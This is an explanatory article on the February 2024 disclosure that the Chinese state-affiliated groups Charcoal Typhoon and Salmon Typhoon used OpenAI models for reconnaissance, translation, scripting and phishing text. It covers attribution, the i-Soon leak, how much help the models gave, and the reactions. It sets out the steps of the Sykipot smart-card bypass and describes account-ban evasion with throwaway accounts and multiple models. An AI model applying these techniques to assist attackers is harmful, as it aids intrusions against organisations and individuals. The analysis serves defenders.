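# Charcoal Typhoon and Salmon Typhoon: Chinese state hackers' use of OpenAI models, disclosed in February 2024

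## The two hacking groups and how they are identified

Charcoal Typhoon and Salmon Typhoon are Microsoft's names for two hacking groups that, in its judgement, work for or with the Chinese state. OpenAI reported on 14 February 2024, in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors*, that both had used its language models for research, translation and help with code, and that it had closed their accounts. Microsoft, which already tracked both groups, published profiles of them the same day. The two companies also named one group each from Russia, Iran and North Korea.

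### OpenAI's models and the tie to Microsoft

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text that answers questions and writes prose or code. In 2023 OpenAI offered its models mainly through ChatGPT, a chatbot it had released to the public in November 2022, and through a service that developers could pay for to connect their own software to the models. OpenAI released GPT-4, its strongest model that year, in March 2023. Users mostly typed a request, read the answer and did the rest of the work themselves. AI agents, models that carry out a task over many steps with software tools and little human direction, became common only later.

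China was not on OpenAI's list of supported countries, so a user there had to disguise their location or use someone else's access. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft explained in February 2024 how the two groups had obtained their accounts or where the people using them were located.

Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, supplied the computing power for its models and sold access to them through its own cloud service, Azure. Its team of security analysts, Microsoft Threat Intelligence, monitors the servers and online identities that known hackers use. The team detected activity from that infrastructure and passed its findings to OpenAI, which could then look for abuse on its own platform. The groups' names and most of the public case for identifying them therefore come from Microsoft, and the accuracy of OpenAI's statement depended on Microsoft having linked the right servers to each group.

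Most of the hackers' requests relate to ordinary stages of an attack. Reconnaissance is gathering information on targets, technologies and weaknesses before an attack. Phishing messages trick people into revealing passwords or opening malicious files, and spear-phishing targets chosen individuals. Scripting is writing short programs to automate tasks. Post-compromise activity is what an attacker does after getting into a system. Microsoft based a set of labels, which it calls LLM-themed techniques, on stages like these. One example is "LLM-informed reconnaissance". OpenAI compared the activity with its earlier red-team assessments, in which experts try to make a system do harm in order to learn what it can do. These tests are meant to measure uplift, which is how much more an attacker can do, or how much faster, with a model than with other available tools.

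### How security companies name and attribute groups

A threat actor is a person or group that security researchers track for carrying out cyberattacks. Researchers seldom know who these people are at the start, when they have only traces such as a piece of malware (malicious software), the servers that control it, and a few victims. Attribution is the judgement that a particular group or state left those traces, and researchers usually reach it in steps.

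According to Microsoft (2023), the company gives a new cluster of activity a temporary name consisting of "Storm" and a four-digit number. Analysts then use Microsoft's data and other companies' reports to try to identify the cluster's servers, tools, victims and motives. Once they have high confidence about the origin or identity of the people behind it, they give the cluster a full name or merge it with a group they already track. Some clusters keep their Storm number indefinitely.

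Microsoft used to take many of its full names for hacking groups from chemical elements. In April 2023 it switched to weather terms, using Typhoon for China, Blizzard for Russia, Sandstorm for Iran and Sleet for North Korea. The word in front only distinguishes groups from the same country. Chromium became Charcoal Typhoon and Sodium became Salmon Typhoon, but the analysis behind each name stayed the same. Microsoft uses its country names for hackers who act on a state's behalf or under its direction, so a Typhoon group need not be a government unit. "State-affiliated", the term Microsoft and OpenAI used in February 2024, covers both officials and contractors.

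Other security companies have their own names for these groups. Charcoal Typhoon overlaps with the groups that CrowdStrike calls Aquatic Panda, Recorded Future calls RedHotel and Secureworks calls Bronze University. Salmon Typhoon overlaps with CrowdStrike's Maverick Panda and with APT4, a name from a numbered series of "advanced persistent threats" that the security firm Mandiant made popular. CrowdStrike says the competing naming systems exist because each company sees different networks and victims. Two companies may therefore define a group's boundaries differently, which is why Microsoft writes that Charcoal Typhoon "overlaps with" RedHotel, not that they are the same group.

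Different companies' names for hacking groups do not always match exactly. Microsoft's list shows the name APT27 beside two separate groups, Circle Typhoon and Linen Typhoon. Microsoft and CrowdStrike published a joint table of equivalent names in June 2025, but Microsoft said in *Announcing a new strategic collaboration to bring clarity to threat actor naming* that the aim was not to create a single naming standard.

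### Charcoal Typhoon and i-Soon

Microsoft says Charcoal Typhoon has a broad scope. The group has targeted governments, universities, communications infrastructure, oil and gas companies and IT firms, mostly in Taiwan, Thailand, Mongolia, Malaysia, France and Nepal. It has also taken an interest in people and institutions worldwide that oppose China's policies. Intelligence services normally target governments and oil companies, while individual critics are at least as much a concern for political police. A leak within days of the disclosure suggested why one group might pursue both kinds of target.

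An anonymous user posted more than 500 files from i-Soon, a Chinese security contractor also called Anxun, on the code-sharing site GitHub. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, dates the upload to 16 February 2024, two days after OpenAI and Microsoft's disclosure. Recorded Future's *Attributing i-SOON* (2024) dates it to 18 February. The discrepancy is probably because the files appeared on the 16th and a Taiwanese analyst publicised them later, as the news site The Record reported. Both dates are too late for the public leak to have informed Microsoft's profile. Unit 42 judged with high confidence that the files were genuine, and two i-Soon employees told the Associated Press that the company and the police were investigating the leak.

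The files included contracts, lists of targets, product manuals and staff chats. I-Soon's clients were the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police; the Ministry of State Security, the main civilian intelligence service; and the armed forces. Recorded Future considers it almost certain that i-Soon attacked governments or companies in places that include five of the six on Microsoft's list for Charcoal Typhoon, all except France.

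Recorded Future's analysts then compared the leak with their own records of RedHotel. They had already placed the group in Chengdu, where i-Soon turned out to have 122 of its 159 employees, including all of its technical staff. In 2017 and 2018, domains registered by an associate of i-Soon's chief executive shared a server with an address from a domain that RedHotel also used. Screenshots in an i-Soon manual matched a disguised version of ShadowPad whose main user had been RedHotel. ShadowPad is a backdoor (a program that gives an attacker lasting remote access) that Chinese groups trade privately.

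The overlap in victims is better evidence. The leak refers to data taken from Nepal Telecom in May 2021, and that same month Recorded Future saw what looked like stolen data flowing from the company to a RedHotel server. It found similar matches for Cambodia's finance ministry and for universities in Hong Kong. The use of ShadowPad alone would be much weaker evidence, because Recorded Future has tracked more than 13 Chinese groups that use it, and Unit 42 warned that this kind of sharing makes attribution harder.

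Recorded Future concluded that RedHotel was probably one of three teams inside i-Soon and the one that broke into networks. The second team, which it calls RedAlpha, stole passwords through large-scale phishing, and the third, Poison Carp, attacked mobile phones.

A year later, on 5 March 2025, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment of eight i-Soon employees and two officers of the Ministry of Public Security. The U.S. Department of Justice's *10 Chinese Nationals Charged With Large-Scale Hacking Of U.S. And International Victims* alleges that i-Soon hacked email accounts, phones, servers and websites from about 2016 to 2023. The company allegedly worked with at least 43 bureaus of the two ministries and charged them about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. The alleged victims include the US Defense Intelligence Agency, two New York newspapers, the New York State Assembly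 and the foreign ministries of Taiwan, India, South Korea and Indonesia.

Some of these jobs came as orders from a ministry. In other cases, i-Soon staff broke in on their own initiative and then looked for a buyer. The company also advertised a product that sent phishing emails, created files containing malware and cloned victims' websites, so its customers could automate much of a phishing campaign without a language model. US officials told reporters that using private firms gave Beijing plausible deniability, according to The Record's *US charges Chinese nationals in cyberattacks on Treasury, dissidents and more*.

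The charges remain allegations, and all ten defendants were at large when prosecutors announced the case. Tucker and Kang (2025), in *12 Chinese hackers and officials charged by U.S. prosecutors*, quoted a Chinese embassy spokesman who suggested the accusations were a "smear". They also reported that i-Soon had shrunk and moved offices since the leak but was still operating.

The government connects the name Charcoal Typhoon to i-Soon in an FBI notice from the same day, *Beijing Leveraging Freelance Hackers and Information Security Companies to Compromise Computer Networks* (2025). The notice lists eight names under which researchers publicly track i-Soon's activities, including Charcoal Typhoon, Chromium, Aquatic Panda, Red Hotel, Red Alpha and Hassium.

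Microsoft's own list does not confirm the tie between Charcoal Typhoon and i-Soon, which rests on Recorded Future, other outside researchers and the FBI. A version from April 2026 gives "isoon" as an alias of a different group, Houndstooth Typhoon (formerly Hassium), as does Malpedia's *Houndstooth Typhoon*, an entry in a public malware reference. The two positions may be compatible. Houndstooth Typhoon also has the alias "deepclif", and Recorded Future gives Deepcliff as another name for RedAlpha, the phishing team, so Microsoft may have applied the company's name to that team alone.

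None of this shows that i-Soon staff held the OpenAI accounts. The FBI and the Justice Department did not mention OpenAI in either announcement. According to Unit 42, the leaked chats run from November 2018 to January 2023. They end about two months after ChatGPT's release, so they are very unlikely to cover the activity that Microsoft called recent in February 2024. Since Charcoal Typhoon and RedHotel only partly overlap, people outside the company may have done some of what Microsoft attributes to Charcoal Typhoon.

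### Salmon Typhoon and Sykipot

Much less is publicly known about the people behind Salmon Typhoon. Microsoft calls the group sophisticated and says it has operated for more than a decade, with quiet periods and renewed activity shortly before the disclosure. It has previously targeted American defence contractors, government agencies and organisations that work on cryptographic technology. It used malware that Microsoft calls Win32/Wkysol to keep access to the computers it broke into.

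Most of the older literature calls this program Sykipot. In an analysis for the security company Trend Micro, Sabrina Lei Sioting listed Wkysol as Microsoft's name for the backdoor and Sykipot as the name used by Kaspersky and Symantec. Trend Micro dates the first variants to 2007. Those variants collected details of the infected machine and its network connections and sent them to the attackers' server.

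In January 2012 AlienVault, a security firm that later became part of AT&T Cybersecurity, described a Sykipot variant that could get past the US Defense Department's smart cards. These cards are a form of two-factor authentication, in which an employee needs both the card, which holds a digital certificate, and a PIN to log on.

1. The target received a spear-phishing email with a PDF file. Opening it exploited a flaw in Adobe's software, for which no fix yet existed, and installed the malware.
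2. The malware recorded keystrokes, including the PIN, along with the title of the window in which the victim typed them.
3. It listed the certificates on the computer. Windows adds a card's certificate to this store when the user inserts the card.
4. It loaded a component of ActivClient, the commercial software through which the department's computers communicated with the cards.
5. While the card sat in the reader, the malware used the stolen PIN and the certificate to log on to protected systems as the employee. The attackers could send it an extra module written for the particular system they wanted to enter.

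The method worked only while the card was inserted, so the attackers could log on only when the employee was at the desk. This also made their log-ons hard to tell from genuine ones. AlienVault found the variant in dozens of attack samples from the preceding year and concluded that it was compiled in March 2011.

SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Reportedly Using Sykipot Variant to Attack Defense Department Smart Cards* reported that nobody knew what data, if any, the attackers had taken. The maker of ActivClient told the site that, on its first assessment, the problem had nothing to do with its software. AlienVault traced the attacks to servers in China but named no group. The malware links the attacks to Salmon Typhoon, although Chinese groups sometimes share malware, as the ShadowPad case shows. If Salmon Typhoon was responsible, it had people who could write code against a specialised authentication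 system about twelve years before Microsoft observed it asking a chatbot to find coding errors.

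## What OpenAI and Microsoft reported on 14 February 2024

OpenAI and Microsoft published separate accounts of the same activity. OpenAI described each of the five groups in a single sentence. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) profiles them at greater length and sorts the hackers' requests into named techniques. Both companies summarised the requests without quoting any.

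### Charcoal Typhoon's requests

According to OpenAI, Charcoal Typhoon researched companies and cybersecurity tools, debugged code, generated scripts and created text that was probably for phishing. Microsoft reported the same kinds of coding help and deceptive text, and added that the group asked for translations and researched specific technologies, platforms and vulnerabilities. Only Microsoft reported that the group asked about advanced commands and how to gain deeper access to a system and control over it. Microsoft called the whole effort "a limited exploration" of how the models could support the group's technical work.

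Research on companies helps spies decide whom to attack and whom to impersonate, since a ministry's trusted supplier may be easier to break into than the ministry. Many security tools are useful to both administrators and intruders, such as scanners that find machines lacking an update. A script can run one command on hundreds of computers.

Charcoal Typhoon had an obvious use for translation, because five of the six places where it mostly operated have a main language other than Chinese. Clumsy grammar is often a sign of a phishing email. Microsoft's *Navigating cyberthreats and strengthening defenses in the era of AI*, a companion report published the same day, said that attackers' use of AI had brought an influx of perfectly written emails. MITRE, an American non-profit, keeps a public catalogue of attackers' methods called ATT&CK. Its entry on AI tools, which Positive Technologies' *T1588.007*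 reproduces, compares such use to outsourcing, since the attacker gives the model a job that a person would otherwise do.

Neither company reported that Charcoal Typhoon had sent a phishing email written with a model or used the commands in a victim's network. Microsoft called the questions about commands "representative of post-compromise behavior", which describes what such commands are usually for. The group may have been inside a network when it asked, preparing for an attack, or trying out the model.

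### Salmon Typhoon's requests

OpenAI reported that Salmon Typhoon translated technical papers, looked up public information on several intelligence agencies and regional hacking groups, got help with code, and researched common ways to hide processes on a system. Microsoft said the group also asked about notable people, regional geopolitics, US influence and "internal affairs" (Microsoft did not specify whose). The group used the model to find and fix coding errors and showed an interest in particular file types, according to Microsoft. Microsoft compared many of the questions to ordinary search engine use and thought the group was testing how good the model was as a source on sensitive subjects.

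A translated paper can help an analyst who reads little English judge which of a defence contractor's technologies are worth stealing, or understand documents that colleagues have already stolen. Neither company said whether the papers were public, and they could plausibly have been stolen. Microsoft wrote in March 2026 that attackers were using models to translate content and summarise stolen data.

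Questions about people and intelligence agencies could help the group choose targets, but they could equally help it write a briefing that involves no hacking. A group that studies other hackers may want to learn how investigators caught those hackers.

The questions about files and processes belong to a later stage of an operation. An intruder has to find the valuable material among many thousands of files, and searching by file type reduces the number to check. Spies who want to stay for months also try to hide their processes, or running programs, because an administrator who lists the processes on a computer may notice one that does not belong there. If the group had also built the smart-card malware of 2011, the question about hiding processes was elementary for it. That fits Microsoft's view that the group was trying the model out.

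Microsoft reported a refusal only for Salmon Typhoon. The group asked for help developing code "with potential malicious intent", and the model declined. Microsoft did not describe the code, say how many such requests the group made or report whether it tried again in different words. OpenAI did not mention the refusal.

A model has little information beyond what the user types, and a request to translate a paper or correct a script may not show its purpose. Neither company reported that the model refused these requests, or requests to explain how to hide a process. They reported no refusals for Charcoal Typhoon either, although OpenAI judged that some of the text the group obtained was likely for phishing.

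### Microsoft's labels and the other three groups

The groups from the other countries made broadly similar requests. Forest Blizzard, a Russian military intelligence group, asked about satellite communications and radar, possibly for the war in Ukraine. North Korea's Emerald Sleet looked for experts on the country and drafted text likely meant for spear-phishing. Iran's Crimson Sandstorm generated phishing emails, including one to lure prominent feminists to a website the attackers had built. *Microsoft says Iran, North Korea, Russia and China are beginning to use* (Bajak, 2024) described Iran and North Korea as the main users and Russia and China as lesser ones, but neither OpenAI nor Microsoft published figures to support that ranking.

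Microsoft gave each Chinese group four labels. Across all five groups it used seven:

| Microsoft's label | Charcoal Typhoon (China) | Salmon Typhoon (China) | Forest Blizzard (Russia) | Emerald Sleet (North Korea) | Crimson Sandstorm (Iran) | Defined in the appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-informed reconnaissance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| LLM-enhanced scripting techniques | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
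| LLM-supported social engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LLM-refined operational command techniques | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| LLM-aided technical translation and explanation | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| LLM-assisted vulnerability research | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| LLM-enhanced anomaly detection evasion | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Social engineering means manipulating people into giving access or information, and phishing is its most common form. Anomaly detection evasion means making malicious activity look normal to security software.

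Microsoft wanted MITRE to add these techniques to its catalogues so that defenders could use the same terms. It defined nine techniques in an appendix that it called a full list. Four of the nine, such as using a model to get around two-factor authentication, do not appear in the profiles of any of the five groups. The appendix also omits two labels used in the profiles. One is "LLM-refined operational command techniques", which Microsoft applied only to the two Chinese groups.

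The label that sets the Chinese groups apart therefore has no published definition, and Microsoft used it for rather different things. It covered advanced commands and deeper access to systems for Charcoal Typhoon, and an interest in file types and concealment for Salmon Typhoon. Microsoft took that interest as a sign that Salmon Typhoon was trying to refine its methods. The Record's *OpenAI shuts down accounts linked to 5 nation-state hacking groups* went further than Microsoft's wording and said the two groups were "improving their operational command techniques".

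The labels also overlap. When Salmon Typhoon asked how to hide processes, Microsoft filed this under operational commands, but it filed Crimson Sandstorm's request for code to evade detection under evasion. It counted Charcoal Typhoon's research on vulnerabilities as reconnaissance but gave Emerald Sleet's a separate label. The number of labels beside a group's name is therefore a poor measure of how much the group did or how dangerous it was.

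OpenAI adopted Microsoft's scheme for its own reports that October. *CyberAv3ngers* (2024), OpenAI's case study of an Iranian group, uses the label "LLM-assisted post compromise activity" for questions about extracting passwords from computers. This label is clearer than "operational command techniques" and seems to cover some of the same activities.

### How the companies found the accounts

Microsoft spotted the activity because it came from infrastructure the company had already tied to the five groups. At the time, it was using automated systems to help track more than 300 threat actors, including 160 it linked to states. After Microsoft shared its findings, OpenAI identified and closed the groups' accounts. Microsoft reported that all accounts and "assets" associated with the groups had been disabled, but did not explain what the assets were.

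This method can expose a hacker whose requests look harmless. Without the link to a known server, a user who wants a technical paper translated looks like any student or engineer. But the method works only on hackers who connect through infrastructure that someone has already identified. A member of Salmon Typhoon who used a new identity and a connection with no known ties to the group could have avoided detection.

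OpenAI found another suspected Chinese group in a similar way later in 2024. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) reports that the group sent phishing emails to some OpenAI employees in a failed attempt to infect their computers. A source that OpenAI considered credible warned the company, whose investigators examined the infrastructure behind the emails and found a cluster of ChatGPT accounts using it.

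Neither company disclosed when Microsoft first noticed the two groups' activity, when it told OpenAI or when OpenAI closed the accounts, so it is unclear how quickly they acted. Microsoft dates Salmon Typhoon's use of the models to "throughout 2023" and Charcoal Typhoon's only to "recent operations". Microsoft may have discovered Salmon Typhoon's use late and reconstructed the earlier months from records, in which case the group went unnoticed for most of a year. It may also have discovered the use early, and the companies may have left the accounts open for a time to study them.

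### Microsoft's principles and the exemption for Bing

In the announcement, Microsoft set out four principles for dealing with the use of AI by state hackers, groups that run long-term manipulation campaigns, and the criminal syndicates it tracks.

- **Action against users.** When Microsoft detects one of these groups using its AI services, it will take steps such as disabling accounts, ending services or limiting access.
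- **Notice to other providers.** When it detects a group using another company's AI, it will promptly tell that company and share the relevant data. The other company can then check the findings and act under its own policies.
- **Collaboration.** It will regularly exchange information with others about how these groups use AI.
- **Transparency.** It will inform the public about its actions, including the nature and extent of the use it finds in its own systems, "as appropriate".

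The second principle describes much of what Microsoft had just done with OpenAI. The first goes further than ordinary terms of service because it bars users for who they are. Tom Burt, Microsoft's vice president for customer security, told Reuters that the company did not want the groups it tracks to have the technology, whether or not they had broken a law or a rule. He justified the ban by saying AI was "both new and incredibly powerful", according to the Reuters story republished by Carrier Management.

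According to the same story, the ban did not extend to products such as Microsoft's search engine, Bing. If many of the Salmon Typhoon questions that Microsoft had described resembled web searches, the group could still put similar questions to Bing. It would lose the convenience of a written answer and would have to get help with code and translation elsewhere.

### What the companies withheld

Burt and OpenAI's head of threat intelligence, Bob Rotsted, would not tell Reuters how much the groups had used the models or how many accounts OpenAI had closed, so the findings could be based on a handful of conversations or on thousands. Both companies had promised in their announcements to inform the public about the "nature and extent" of such use, "as appropriate" in Microsoft's wording and "when warranted" in OpenAI's. The material they published that day described the nature of the use but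 gave almost no measure of its extent.

OpenAI and Microsoft also published no prompts, so readers cannot tell whether "research common ways processes could be hidden" refers to one general question or a long exchange about a particular computer. It is also unclear whether the text that OpenAI thought was likely meant for phishing looked suspicious in itself or only because of who had requested it. Publishing the prompts might have helped the hackers work out what investigators had seen, but neither company gave that reason in its announcement.

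OpenAI disclosed more about this within months. Its SweetSpecter case study lists a dozen paraphrased requests, including one for email themes that would interest government employees. Anthropic, a rival AI company, later reported 13,873 observations of malicious activity and mapped them all to categories in MITRE's catalogue.

The companies also did not identify the model versions the groups used. OpenAI compared the activity with tests of GPT-4 but did not say that the groups had used that model. If "throughout 2023" is literal, Salmon Typhoon must have started with an older model, since GPT-4 came out only in March. The companies also did not say whether the groups used the chatbot or connected their own software to the models. Connecting their own software would have made large-scale automation easier.

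Microsoft called the five profiles "a sample of observed activity", chosen to illustrate the techniques defenders should track. It may therefore have seen other groups, or other activity by these five, that it did not describe.

### What closing an account achieves

Closing an account cuts off its user immediately, but the user keeps any translations or working scripts they have already saved. To regain access, the hackers have to set up new accounts, and each one is another chance to make a mistake that investigators can trace. OpenAI also planned to use what it learned from the closed accounts to improve its safeguards.

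Blocking accounts also does little to stop a determined group from returning. AVIXA's *Microsoft and OpenAI* (2024) reported that Sherrod DeGrippo, Microsoft's director of threat intelligence strategy, acknowledged that it would not prevent attackers from creating new ones. She added that Microsoft would not necessarily see everything. OpenAI said in its announcement that "we will not be able to stop every instance" of misuse. Neither company reported at the time whether Charcoal Typhoon or Salmon Typhoon had tried to return.

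OpenAI's *Operation "ScopeCreep"* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer, either a person or a group, who signed up with temporary email addresses, used each account for one conversation about one improvement to the code, and then abandoned it. Banning an account does not hinder an owner who has already abandoned it. OpenAI still detected the cluster through its system for spotting cyber abuse and got the site hosting the malware to remove the malware, which probably did more damage to the operation than the bans.

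Hackers can also turn to another company's model. By October 2025, OpenAI was finding attackers who used several models at once. Its investigator Ben Nimmo said in Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) that this left OpenAI's investigators with "just a glimpse" of how attackers used any one model. In one case involving phishing and scripting, OpenAI could not confirm whether the actors had later automated their work or, if so, whose model they had used.

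## How much the models helped, and how people reacted

OpenAI's announcement made two claims of different strength about how little its models helped. Under the headline, OpenAI wrote that its findings showed the models offer "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious cyber work. Further down, it wrote only that the groups' activity was consistent with earlier red-team assessments, in which GPT-4 had added little to what people could already do with public tools that don't use AI. The second claim is easier to defend because it relies on the tests for evidence and says only that the hackers' activity was consistent with them.

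### The grounds for the judgement

The groups mostly wanted information, translations and help with simple code. In a Reuters story republished by Carrier Management, Tom Burt of Microsoft said that the hackers were "just using this technology like any other user" and that neither Microsoft nor OpenAI had seen them make a breakthrough. This is good evidence that the hackers had not found a new way to attack, but weaker evidence that they got little help, since ordinary users also use chatbots to save work on translation and debugging. Microsoft described AI as "another productivity tool" for attackers.

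Microsoft also reported that it had found no significant attacks using the models it monitored closely, and that neither it nor OpenAI had yet seen particularly novel techniques. But a model's contribution to an attack is hard to spot from outside, because a phishing email looks the same to its recipient whether a model or a fluent speaker wrote it. Neither company explained how it had searched for such attacks, and Microsoft's statement does not cover models they did not monitor.

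The *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's March 2023 account of the model's risks, describes how the company hired outside cybersecurity experts to test GPT-4 on software vulnerabilities and social engineering.

The experts checked whether GPT-4 could help find, assess and exploit vulnerabilities. It could explain some flaws if the source code was short enough to fit in its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. It did poorly at building exploits, the code that uses a flaw to break into a system. OpenAI published one example in which GPT-4 listed five weaknesses in a piece of code, including an outdated method of protecting passwords and a secret key written into the program itself.

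The experts tested GPT-4 on three social engineering tasks: identifying targets, spear-phishing and bait-and-switch phishing. It struggled to list targets and to use recent information, but it drafted realistic messages when given enough background on a target. One expert used it in a typical phishing workflow to write emails aimed at a company's employees.

OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 did not improve on existing tools for reconnaissance, exploiting vulnerabilities or navigating a network. It was worse than those tools at discovering unknown flaws. OpenAI attributed this to the model's small context window and its tendency to hallucinate, or make things up. It conceded that GPT-4 might speed up some tasks, such as reading through logs or summarising data collected in an attack.

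The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested early versions of GPT-4 on the harder task of acting on their own. Its researchers connected the model to a simple program that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself. The tasks included phishing a particular person and hiding its traces on a server. The researchers found the model ineffective at copying itself and gathering resources without help. That result has little bearing on Charcoal Typhoon or Salmon Typhoon, because their members could do whatever the model could not.

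The cybersecurity experts' tests also only loosely matched what the two groups asked for. The tests focused on the difficult parts of an attack and on phishing, while the groups mostly asked for translation, scripts and background research. OpenAI did not report testing whether the models could translate a technical paper or fix a script, or measuring how much time they might save a hacker.

It did report such a comparison for research on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. Testers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to search engines, and finished sooner with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours, without losing accuracy. Microsoft likened many of Salmon Typhoon's questions to web searches, so the group may have saved time in the same way.

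### The British assessment of January 2024

Three weeks before the disclosure, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, which estimated how much AI would help different attackers over the next two years. Its scale runs from "minimal uplift" through "moderate uplift" and "uplift" to "significant uplift", so "uplift" alone ranks above "moderate uplift".

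| Stage of an attack | Highly capable states | Capable states, companies selling to states, organised crime | Less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Phishing and other social engineering, passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base |
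| Lateral movement (spreading through a network) | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Exfiltration (taking data out) | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

If the contractor i-Soon was behind Charcoal Typhoon, the group belongs in the middle column of the NCSC's table, with companies that sell to states. The NCSC expected such attackers to gain most in phishing and in identifying valuable data to steal, and least in writing malware and moving through networks. Charcoal Typhoon asked for help with both kinds of task, including deceptive text and commands for deeper access to a system.

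The NCSC and OpenAI agreed on the kind of change to expect. The British agency's analysts wrote that the threat up to 2025 would come from "evolution and enhancement" of existing techniques, and its chief executive, Lindy Cameron, called attackers' use of AI "evolutionary not revolutionary" in *Global ransomware threat expected to rise with AI*. The agency held much the same view in May 2025, in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*.

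The NCSC sounded more worried about the consequences. It judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks. This does not contradict OpenAI's view, since many small gains can add up to more attacks. The two differ on reconnaissance, where OpenAI saw no improvement over existing tools and the NCSC expected a moderate one. This is partly because OpenAI had tested one model, while the NCSC was looking two years ahead at AI in general, including models that a state might train on its own stock of malware. Outsiders cannot check the NCSC's ratings, because the agency draws on classified intelligence and published no measurements.

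Researchers at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, reached a similar view in DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024), dated the day after the disclosure. They found that language models did not appear to outperform existing tools at discovering vulnerabilities, but they expected models to help attackers, especially those with few resources, gather public information faster and on a larger scale.

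### Objections to the judgement

OpenAI and Microsoft could describe only the accounts they had found, and more careful hackers may have done more with the models. The red-team results apply to undetected hackers too, because they were using a model that testers had found poor at building exploits. OpenAI's experts had access to early versions with fewer safeguards than the public one. But a state group could have spent months on a problem that the testers tried briefly, and combined GPT-4 with other tools or other companies' models.

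Nobody measured how much time the hackers saved. In OpenAI's defence, its claim concerned what attackers could do, and it had already conceded in the system card that GPT-4 might make some work faster. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) later described how North Korea's Emerald Sleet, one of the groups named in the February 2024 disclosure, had researched a known Windows vulnerability. It said that models let attackers do this "more efficiently than traditional manual research", but gave no figure for the gain.

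OpenAI and Microsoft would have been embarrassed to find that GPT-4 had greatly helped foreign spies, so both had a reason to play down its help. But Microsoft also had a reason to exaggerate the threat, because it sells protection against hackers and promoted Copilot for Security in the same post. A stronger reason to trust their finding is that the NCSC, which had no model to sell, had reached a broadly similar view before the disclosure. Its agreement supports the general claim that AI was improving old techniques, but it cannot confirm how much these two groups gained from their accounts, which only OpenAI and Microsoft had the records to assess.

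The judgement also concerned the models available at the time. By March 2026 OpenAI had released its first general-purpose model with safeguards for what it classes as "High" cyber capability, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

### Saved time and new abilities

Much of the disagreement over "limited" help comes from treating speed and capability as one thing. An example with invented figures separates them.

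Suppose a hacker works 40 hours a week and spends eight of them (20%) on translation and scripting. If a model halves the time these tasks take, the hacker saves four hours, or 10% of the week. Each operation then takes 90% as long, so a team that uses the saved hours for further operations can run about 11% more of them (1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.11). The model has not made any new attacks possible. Even if it did all the translation and scripting instantly, the hacker would save only 20% of the week, because the other work would take just as long.

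If a model built a working exploit that nobody on the team could build, the attack would not have happened without the model, so hours saved would be the wrong measure of its help. OpenAI's testers looked mainly for help that gave attackers a new capability like this, and found little.

OpenAI could therefore be right about capability even if the groups gained the 10% in the example, or some other amount. Defenders would then face more of the attacks they already knew. But saving time can also increase what a group is able to do. If models make translation faster, a contractor working for a fixed fee might take on a target it would otherwise have left alone because it couldn't afford the translation.

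### Official and expert reactions

Liu Pengyu, the spokesman of China's embassy in Washington, said it opposed "groundless smears and accusations against China" and that China wanted AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable". He did not dispute any particular finding in the remarks Reuters quoted. Officials from Russia, Iran and North Korea did not immediately reply to Reuters. Calling the whole accusation groundless goes too far, because several security companies had tracked the two groups for years before anyone linked them to ChatGPT. But Microsoft and OpenAI published no prompts, account details or server addresses, so outsiders could not check the link to specific OpenAI accounts for themselves.

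Burt defended Microsoft's ban on the grounds that AI was so new and powerful, yet he also said the hackers had used it like anyone else. These statements are in tension, but both make sense if the ban was a precaution against what the groups might do with later models. Microsoft also gave up little by refusing service to known spies.

Bob Rotsted of OpenAI called the announcement one of the first times, "if not the first", that an AI company had publicly discussed how hackers use its technology. Western officials had been warning of such misuse since 2023, but gave few specifics. The NCSC wrote in January 2024 that attackers of every type were already using AI, but did not name any. OpenAI and Microsoft named the groups and described the kinds of requests they made, so other investigators could compare this information with their own findings.

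The specialists Bajak quoted for the Associated Press were more critical. Amit Yoran, chief executive of the security company Tenable, said "of course" bad actors were using language models, and that this became inevitable when "Pandora's Box was opened". Critics had called ChatGPT's release in November 2022 hasty and said security was an afterthought. If OpenAI's judgement was right, the release had not yet given state hackers much they didn't already have. That would rebut the complaint for 2023, but not for stronger models released later.

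Gary McGraw, co-founder of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, asked why companies did not build more secure models "instead of selling defensive tools for a problem they are helping to create". OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to refuse malicious cybersecurity requests, and the model refused to help Salmon Typhoon with suspect code. Most of the groups' other requests looked harmless, so stricter refusals would have done little to stop them. McGraw's criticism applies more to phishing text, which OpenAI believed Charcoal Typhoon had obtained.

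Edward Amoroso, a professor at New York University and former security chief of AT&T, accepted that the threat might not be immediately obvious, but he expected language models to become "one of the most powerful weapons" of every country's military. The modest findings of February 2024 neither support nor refute his forecast.

### The dispute over surveillance

On 20 February 2024, the well-known American security writer Bruce Schneier argued in *Microsoft Is Spying on Users of Its AI Tools* (Schneier, 2024) that Microsoft and OpenAI could only have detected the hackers by spying on chat sessions. He assumed that the terms of service allowed this and said he was not surprised.

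Readers objected in the comments on his post. One suggested that investigators might have found the hackers by other means and only then noticed them using a chatbot, or might have spotted suspicious traffic before looking at any conversation. Another compared the monitoring to an email provider's spam filter. A third pointed out that AI companies run classifiers, programs that score each request for signs of problems such as hacking or self-harm, and log the results. An unusual number of alerts from one place could then start an investigation.

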